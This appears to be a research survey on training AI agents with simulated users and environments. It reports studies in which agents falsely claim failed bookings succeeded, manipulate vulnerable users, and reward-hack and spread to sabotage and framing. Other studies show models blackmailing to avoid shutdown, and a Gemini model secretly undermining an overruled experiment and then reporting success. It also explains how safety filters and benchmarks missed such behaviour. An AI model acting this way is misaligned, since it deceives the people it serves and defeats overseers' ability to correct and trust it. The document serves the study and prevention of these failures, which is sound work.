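The *TellOnce* agent stores corrections as written rules, each with a scope. Where possible, it also prepares a check that runs while the agent works. The checks matter because agents often ignore rules they can read. In a test based on one real user's coding history, six models followed 32% of that user's preferences with no rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70% when the rules came with explicit checks.

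In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected agents on a set of learning tasks. The rules were then final, and the agents got no more feedback. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it violated a preference on 14% of travel-planning requests, compared with 57% for the same model without memory. On a second benchmark, the rates were 35% with memory and nearly 100% without. The test tasks were new, so the agent had learned something that carried over to them. But the same simulated profiles supplied both the corrections and the standard for the final test, so following a preference that a profile got wrong would still have counted as a success.

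### An easier customer than the real one

Real customers are harder to serve than simulated ones. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 64% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 78%.

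Differences in how people and GPT-4o write may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return.

Real and simulated customers also react differently when things go wrong, which is more worrying for an agent that is supposed to learn from corrections. People were more likely to accuse the agent or complain, while GPT-4o changed its approach more than twice as often, for instance by politely offering another email address. When the agent makes a mistake, a simulated customer may therefore offer a way around it instead of correcting it. But Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words across whole conversations, so they can't say how customers responded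 to any particular error.

The customers simulated by GPT-5.1 also gave the agent higher average ratings than people did for being humanlike and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for finishing the task. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. They considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures.

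Some of those conversations probably reached a valid result that the benchmark didn't count, or ended in a correct refusal. But a person playing the customer can't see the database, so they might also have recorded a success when the agent falsely reported a refund. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that people's judgements are the better training signal for honesty.

Simulated customers resemble some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen the tasks so that a GPT-4o agent succeeded half the time on average with a simulated customer. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45% of the time overall, but 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among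 people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the second group had only 22 members.

Results with simulated and real users also differed on individual tasks. The agent succeeded with 31% of US participants on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and with 39% on tasks it had completed in three of five runs. Chance could explain part of this, because with only five runs per task, a task that failed every time partly through bad luck will look easier on the next attempt. Chance can't easily explain the difference between dialects, since both groups drew on the same tasks.

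Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. In the failures with people, the customer had usually misunderstood something or left something out. A developer who corrected only the simulated failures would mostly teach the agent to carry out clear requests more accurately, and would give it little practice at helping confused customers.

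Better prompts may not fix the mismatch. Seshadri and colleagues reduced it for some groups by telling the simulated customer to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on all their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The prompt made some features of the messages more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 on their 100-point scale.

### Whether the gains reach real people

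An unrealistic simulated user could still be useful for training an assistant. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changing only the simulated user. Two judge models, which were given what the user wanted, scored each conversation, and training raised the scores. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better response at every turn.

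| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a role-played user, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with a role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The first assistant's score in its own simulator rose from 69 to 89 out of 100, but people could not tell the difference. This is one of the clearest cases in the literature where improvement in a simulator did not predict improvement in real use.

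Suh and colleagues think that role-played users are too predictable, so an assistant trained with them practises on a narrow range of conversations. That assistant scored only 73 with the fine-tuned user, compared with 83 for the assistant that had trained with that user. The second assistant also did well with role-played users it had not encountered in training. Testing an agent against a different kind of simulated user is therefore an easy way to find this weakness before involving people.

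Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't reliably produce a better assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. Character descriptions helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the plain role-played user beat the original assistant 55% of the time, compared with 61% for the one trained with character descriptions and 68% for the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

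Suh and colleagues say that two well-known training systems, CollabLLM and UserRL, use role-played users. *UserRL* (2025) reports that its agents worked well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real ones. Suh and colleagues took the design of their test with people from CollabLLM, which trains assistants to collaborate over several turns. They trained their own assistants rather than testing those two systems, so their result doesn't show that either one fails with people. It does mean that a gain with a role-played user can't replace a test with people.

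Fine-tuning a model on human conversations doesn't fully solve the problem of simulating users for agents with tools. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned this way, scored 62 for similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76 and people compared with each other scored 93. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the customer. A simulated user can improvise when asking for help with a blog post, but one playing a customer who wants to return one of two orders on certain conditions has to follow the script.

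A simulated user can also learn from correction. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge model write a criticism of each attempt to imitate human behaviour. The simulator tried again, given the criticism, and training used both attempts. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on one test of user simulation, up from 0.47 before training and ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.58. This score doesn't measure whether an agent would learn more from such a user, which would need an experiment like Suh and colleagues'.

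### Rewarded for lying about a booking

So far the danger has been wasted training. Feedback from simulated users can also make an agent worse, and the best-known demonstration includes a booking agent much like the one in this report's running example. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. They trained it in rounds:

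1. The assistant talks to simulated users for one or two turns, starting from situations that another language model has written.
2. A language model estimates how satisfied each user would be.
3. The program treats the best-rated conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated as a thumbs down. In a typical round it keeps the top 10 and bottom 10 of 160.
4. KTO updates the assistant on these verdicts, and the next round begins with the updated assistant.

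Nobody told the assistant to deceive anyone. Within a few rounds, it had learned to behave badly in all four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool fails | To claim success or discourage the booking |
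| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that gave away the user's opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinions |

In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the tool's error and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned one. The assistant learned to avoid that feedback by saying the booking had gone through, casting doubt on the trip by asking whether the customer really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or carrying on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details. In the running example, the simulated user sees the error and praises an honest report, but when the error was hidden, the same kind of feedback trained the assistant not to report it.

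How much this matters for real products depends partly on whether real users would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The booking setting is more plausible, because customers can't see the tool's reply, so they need not be gullible, and people do get annoyed when a booking fails.

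The main model was small and dates from 2024. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are far weaker than the agents of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive exists and that a simple training method can find it, but it doesn't measure how often current agents would lie. Williams and colleagues also didn't find more harm in longer conversations of up to ten steps, where their training became unstable.

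### Fooling 2% of users

Williams and colleagues tested whether feedback from sensible users would outweigh feedback from the rest. In the therapy setting, they divided users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit, and the others rewarded sound advice. The assistant saw background information that hinted at each user's group, describing gameable users as easily persuaded or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

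Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. Among 1,000 users, 20 would be gameable. Encouraging everyone would please only those 20, while giving everyone sound advice would please the other 980. An assistant that can tell the groups apart would please all 1,000, so training for satisfaction keeps pushing towards that policy. The assistant still learned to target gameable users when the background information no longer described them as gullible.

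This is a trained counterpart to Cautious, the hypothetical agent that reports a failure only to customers who can see it. Williams and colleagues didn't detect the behavior with standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), on which the assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

They also had a version trained with 10% gameable users reason in private before replying. This reasoning almost never led the model to drop the harmful advice. It usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. A developer who read the reasoning would find some signs of manipulation, but also many sincere-sounding excuses. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

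### Safety data and filters that backfired

One obvious defence is to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Williams and colleagues added two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even at up to 75% of the training data, these did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer would have seen better results for an assistant that was still encouraging drug use.

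The other defence is to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and remove those it considers harmful. Williams and colleagues tried a simple prompt, a prompt with a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The judge could recognise a false claim, but a discouraging remark about the weather looks harmless in a single conversation. Talking customers out of booking may be worse for them than the original lie, because they would have discovered the lie at the airport.

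The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations. The conversations that passed were borderline, but training on many of them still taught the assistant to produce harmful replies. Both failures resemble what happened in Road Runner, where the agent found a new way to die after a Blocker prevented the usual one.

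### When safety training protects

Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in three of Williams and colleagues' settings, leaving out booking. Half of the users in each setting were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more strongly each model pushed the harmful behaviour on gameable users than on the others.

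In the therapy setting, larger models tended to exploit gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that each model exploited them less than every smaller model did. In the advice and politics settings, larger models tended to exploit them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72 respectively.

The reversal between the therapy and advice settings is odd, because both involve a user who is considering something harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find the cause. First they told the model that it was a therapist, and this alone removed the link between model size and exploitation. Next they stated explicitly that some users were vulnerable. Finally they removed the difference in writing style between the two groups of users, and the results came close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models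 seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also seem better at detecting that a user wants approval and at exploiting it.

The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not from size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters but without this training became as exploitative as the smallest chat models. The update method probably matters as well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from replies it was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues' method picked the extremes from a much larger batch, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data.

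Tests before training gave little warning of later exploitation. Three of the models showed none at first, but one of them later showed more than the two smallest models. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy predicted exploitation well, and only in the advice setting.

So safety training before the simulator can protect an agent, but a developer can't assume that it will. A booking agent may be closer to the advice setting than to therapy, since its prompt describes a helpful assistant and it has to guess from a customer's messages how they will take bad news. But this is a guess from two settings, and the experiment included no lies about tools. The users were simulated, the harm scores came from a language model, and the largest model was small by current standards.

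### Showing the user what happened next

The defences so far leave the user's feedback as it is and try to limit the damage. Another approach changes what the user knows before they give feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", in which the evaluator first sees a simulated outcome of the advice.

Their example is a shop assistant. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues count a purchase as −1 if the item lacks the required feature, and no purchase as 0. If price doesn't matter, an item with the feature counts as +1. After an honest answer, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer expects

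0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

and gets −1. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie, because it measures the customer's expectations and the assistant can raise those just by talking.

In RLHS, the simulated customer makes a choice, a model simulates what follows, and the customer gives feedback only after that. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the assistant said about it, so the assistant no longer gets better feedback by raising false hopes. This works even if the simulation is imperfect. Errors in the simulation may make the feedback less accurate, but the assistant can't cause them by flattering the customer.

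Liang and colleagues trained two Llama models this way, with a larger one playing the customer. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero, whereas both rose under hindsight feedback. They then tested the two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person was assigned a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

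| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly identical, so a company that collected only a rating at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The result also shows that training with simulated customers can benefit real people when the feedback concerns the right thing.

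The test was fairly artificial. It covered ten shopping scenarios, participants chose from a short menu of questions and did not spend their own money, and the assistants' answers were generated in advance. The rate of false statements fell from 80% to zero, which is a large change, but ten scenarios are a small sample of what a shop assistant might say.

Hindsight removes only part of the incentive, because the assistant can still influence what the customer does. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a booking simulator worked the same way, a customer who gave up on New York because of the weather would never discover that the tool had failed, and might still thank the agent for its advice. The simulator's log records the error, so a developer could show the error to every customer before asking for feedback, including those who decided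 not to travel.

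## Experiments on training in narrow environments

Showing every customer the error would make the feedback more accurate, but the agent would still learn only from the situations in the simulator. If those situations are few or very alike, training can go wrong in two ways even though the agent does well in the simulator. The agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the environment, such as a checker that counts a booking as made whenever the agent writes "confirmed". Or it may learn the right action but take it only in situations that resemble the training ones, for example by reporting failed flight bookings but not failed hotel bookings.

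### How far a skill carries over

Skills learned in one environment often don't help much in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in one of five text environments at a time, including a shopping site, a household and a grid world, and tested them in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points out of 100. The average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

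Training in the grid world raised the larger model's score there from 67 to 89 but lowered its score on the shopping site from 29 to 10. The same training raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15 to 28, so even the direction of the effect was hard to predict. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study of training across domains, also found that training often lowered performance in other environments.

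Learning carried over very well within a single environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points. A high score on a held-out test from the same simulator, even a harder one, therefore does not show how the agent would do elsewhere. Training on a mixture of environments gave better results overall.

These scores measure skill, and an agent that can't use an unfamiliar shop may do no harm there. Other experiments have measured whether misconduct carries over.

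### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on learning a flaw. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own training environments. The models earned reward by passing automatic tests, which they could do without solving the problem. For example, a program could exit before any test ran, and the environment would record a pass.

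In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models learned about such tricks either from the instructions for each task or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that explained them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models whenever a trick worked.

Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant that will gain influence if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate evidence.

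MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. The hope that an agent praised for admitting one mistake will admit others depends on the same kind of association, so if honesty generalises this way, cheating may too.

The researchers then gave the cheating models ordinary safety training, using human preferences on chat prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) recounts that misconduct fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have missed the remaining misconduct.

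Other work gives reasons to expect this gap. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers who select for good behaviour in chat are relying on that behaviour to carry over when the same model is given tools and other additions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools under identical prompts and policies, and found safety failures in models that had complied in text alone but were then given tools.

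Three remedies worked better in Anthropic's experiment:

- Developers can prevent the cheating, for instance by repairing the tests.
- They can use more varied safety training.
- They can tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this environment, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat, but it has less reason to connect cheating with being malicious. This reduced the broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models.

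Developers who use inoculation still need to repair flawed environments. A booking agent with permission to fool the checker might not become dishonest in general, but it wouldn't learn to book flights. Inoculation seems most useful against flaws that a developer suspects but can't find.

### Partial replications

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat under most training settings when the instructions described the tricks. Broad misconduct was much less consistent. Its rate, averaged over several tests, was 4% to 6% in the worst of these training runs. It reached 13% in one small model that had learned the tricks from documents, mostly because that model framed the human manager in 65% of runs. The largest model's rate of misconduct hardly changed when the instructions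 described the tricks, and the model never learned to cheat from the documents alone.

The results differed from Anthropic's in two other ways. Before any training on coding tasks, the documents increased misconduct in two of the four models, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no increase. Inoculation also had no clear benefit, and models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct in the two most sensitive tests.

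That part of the replication covered only one small model, trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. Golechha and colleagues later found signs that the penalty itself reduces broad misconduct, which would leave less for inoculation to prevent. They also used a stricter judge, because the original judge had counted gibberish and confused answers from weaker models as misconduct.

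Inoculation did work in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions failed, leaving cheating as the way to earn the reward. Cheating models scored 0.25 to 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct from 0 to 1. Inoculation lowered the score to about that of models that had never learned to cheat. Training in a repaired version of the environment also kept misconduct low.

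Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged in a debate, so its stated beliefs would have suggested that the method had worked. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct score was 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents.

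*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another experiment, which trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, in a varied set of flawed coding environments. Both learned to cheat, and they cheated in new environments with a different structure too. But they showed essentially no general misconduct in tests where they could not even guess at a reward.

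It is fairly well established that an agent can learn to exploit a flaw, and it may then look for similar flaws elsewhere. Whether it also starts lying and sabotaging seems to depend on the model and on training details that nobody has fully identified. Either way, a developer of a booking agent has good reason to repair the checker.

### Misconduct that needs a cue

Cues in the prompt may help explain why misconduct can disappear in chat but persist in agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security holes. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave harmful or malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when the researchers told the model to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the coding examples.

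The cue can also be non-technical. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. It never gave a bad answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time for someone bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good conversations can remove much of the fault. After 10,000 such examples, a model first trained only on insecure code still gave bad answers about 0.4% of the time with the coding cue, while the original model gave none. A test without the cue would probably miss the remaining fault.

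Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for bad behaviour. In some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought it back. The effect was weaker when a model trained on its own outputs or when the training data included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both features, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. The cue experiments used small-scale supervised training, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a full training pipeline.

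A simulator contains many possible cues, such as an invented airline, a fixed list of tools or a customer who always writes in complete sentences. An agent could learn to associate either bad or good behaviour with these details. It is harder to notice when good behaviour depends on them, because they are present in every simulator run.

### Training close to the test

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for the cause and a remedy.

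They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In an agentic dilemma, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned before safety training about how an AI in a story would act, including from science fiction. In one scenario, it misbehaved considerably more often when it had a name other than Claude.

The main test put Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, with opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar generated scenarios, selected because the assistant resisted the temptation, reduced the rate only to 15%.

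The researchers then generated new example responses by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the temptation. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

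| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with better reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant what to do. The assistant had no tools and faced no temptation of its own. This data did as well as the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although it looked much less like the test.

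The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of a separate automated audit covering many other situations, while training close to the test did not reduce misconduct on that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Those two models differ in many ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

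The advice needed a final rewriting step to work, even though it was unlike the test. In this step, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Training examples that explain the choice well seem to teach much more than examples that merely avoid doing wrong. The explanations appeared in the visible answers because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning for these datasets.

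For a booking simulator, this suggests adding conversations such as one in which a hotel manager asks whether to tell guests about a lost reservation. The agent would practise explaining why honesty matters without having failed at a booking itself. Nobody has tested whether this would make a booking agent more honest.

A simpler change also helped. Anthropic's chat environments contained harmful requests but no tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to some of them and made the instructions more varied, but didn't change the user's request. The model didn't need the tools for the request, yet it improved faster on the agentic test. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misconduct substantial, but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". Perhaps the mere presence of tools had kept the model from applying its chat training.

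Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Giving a model better reasons for behaving well helps when its good behaviour is too narrow, but flawed checkers still need to be fixed.

### Why a fix can hide the problem

Training an agent to do well on a test can leave a developer knowing less about the agent than if they hadn't trained it. Suppose a booking agent uses ten tools that fail equally often, and it makes a false claim after 20% of each tool's failures. The developer tests only the flight tool and measures a rate of 20%, which is also correct for the other nine tools.

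The developer now trains the agent on failures of the flight tool until the test gives 1%. If nothing else changes, the true rate over all ten tools is

(1% + 9 × 20%) / 10 = 18.1%

The agent's actual rate of lying has fallen by about 2 points, but the rate measured on the test has fallen by 19. A developer who had not trained the agent on the test would know that it lies after one failure in five and would probably not release it, whereas one who had may well release an agent that lies almost as often.

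Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic still consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). If the booking agent lied only when the flight tool failed, the same training would remove nearly all of the problem and the test would still be accurate. Anthropic did train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios close to the blackmail test. But the researchers see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure, which such training would probably leave in place.

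A developer may not know which kind of fault they have. To find out, they can correct the agent on failures of the flight tool and test it on failures of the hotel tool. If the hotel results also improve, the agent has learned something broader. If they don't, the developer still has an accurate measure of the remaining problem. This works only while the hotel cases stay out of training. Kutasov and colleagues now treat improvement on such held-out tests as a standard part of fixing a fault.

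### Teaching the reasons first

Developers can also explain the intended behaviour to a model before showing it any examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. After general pretraining, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. It then trains on examples of the desired behaviour.

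A toy experiment shows how this affects what a model learns from examples. Two copies of a small Llama model were trained on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

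The praise in a booking simulator is ambiguous in the same way, since it fits both Cautious and Candid. Reading documents beforehand might make Candid the more likely result.

Li and colleagues tested this on scenarios in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak secrets or endanger an employee. The examples of good behaviour were all single exchanges in chat.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
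|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples did nearly as well alone. But the advantage of combining them may shrink with more training. When trained on enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the methods.

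The content of the spec mattered too. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases when the spec gave only bare rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed, and 2% when the spec explained why the rules exist. A developer who wants an agent to report failures may therefore get better results by explaining that customers rely on its reports to make other plans than by listing every tool that can fail.

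Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents discussing Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With only general chat training afterwards, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that chose the wrong one. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On agentic tests, the two copies did about equally well, and neither differed clearly from a copy that was not trained on such documents.

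OpenAI had left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so this result partly fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents need accompanying examples. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19%, though the documents, the models and the later training all differed. Together with Jose and Stastny's failed inoculation, this result is a good reason not to rely on documents alone.

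### Making the training set broader

The remaining remedy is to vary the environments. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural networks, explains what to vary by comparing the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may fail on one with six, and one that has seen only metal forks may fail on a wooden one. The training set therefore needs more cases along the dimensions that determine the answer. It also needs variety in details that shouldn't matter, such as lighting, so that the network learns to ignore them.

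A booking agent's decisions should depend on facts such as whether the booking exists and whether the customer has authorised a payment. The customer's spelling and the airline's name shouldn't matter. A simulator with a thousand airlines but only one kind of tool failure would be broad only in details the agent should ignore.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write 7,137 pairs of dilemmas from a model spec. The dilemmas in each pair differed in one key fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had given permission. A blanket rule such as "always refuse" would therefore fail half the time. The model also graded its own answers, using the spec and a marking guide for each dilemma.

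Although all the training consisted of single exchanges, misconduct in the blackmail-type scenarios fell from 79% to 4%. The harm score for requests to use tools for harmful purposes improved less, from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. The results also depended on the grading. Reinforcement learning graded with only the spec raised the harm score to 26.7, while grading with only the marking guides did little to reduce blackmail-type misconduct.

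Broad training can also work as a small addition to ordinary training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning with a few realistic conversations designed to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other benchmarks, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power, though this count doesn't show how large the improvements were. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. This suggests that a simulator doesn't have to cover every subject if it teaches a trait the model can apply elsewhere.

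*ToolHazard* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models as tool-using agents in many synthetic environments where an attacker tries to take control of the agent. The models became safer and better at ordinary tasks, both in separate environments and on an independently built benchmark. Doing nothing counted as failing the task, so an agent could not earn the full reward by refusing everything. A booking simulator needs a similar safeguard, because otherwise an agent could avoid making false claims by never trying to book.

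The fork essay also warns that broader training can backfire. If developers teach an agent to describe itself as a helpful assistant while most of its other training rewards something else, an agent that reasons well enough may conclude that the description is wrong. The effects of extra scenarios about honesty might not last if the same simulator keeps rewarding sales.

The successes are also not fully independent, because Kutasov et al., Li et al. and Zhang et al. all relied heavily on scenarios derived from Anthropic's 2025 work on blackmail and similar misconduct. Success on these tests doesn't show how the models behave in other kinds of settings.

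### New simulations, new failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) created new simulated workplaces, ran models from six companies in them, and read the transcripts for misconduct. They usually ran each model 20 times per scenario.

In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional AI project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. After the project leader overruled it, the model secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Most of the 11 made some unauthorised changes but told the team.

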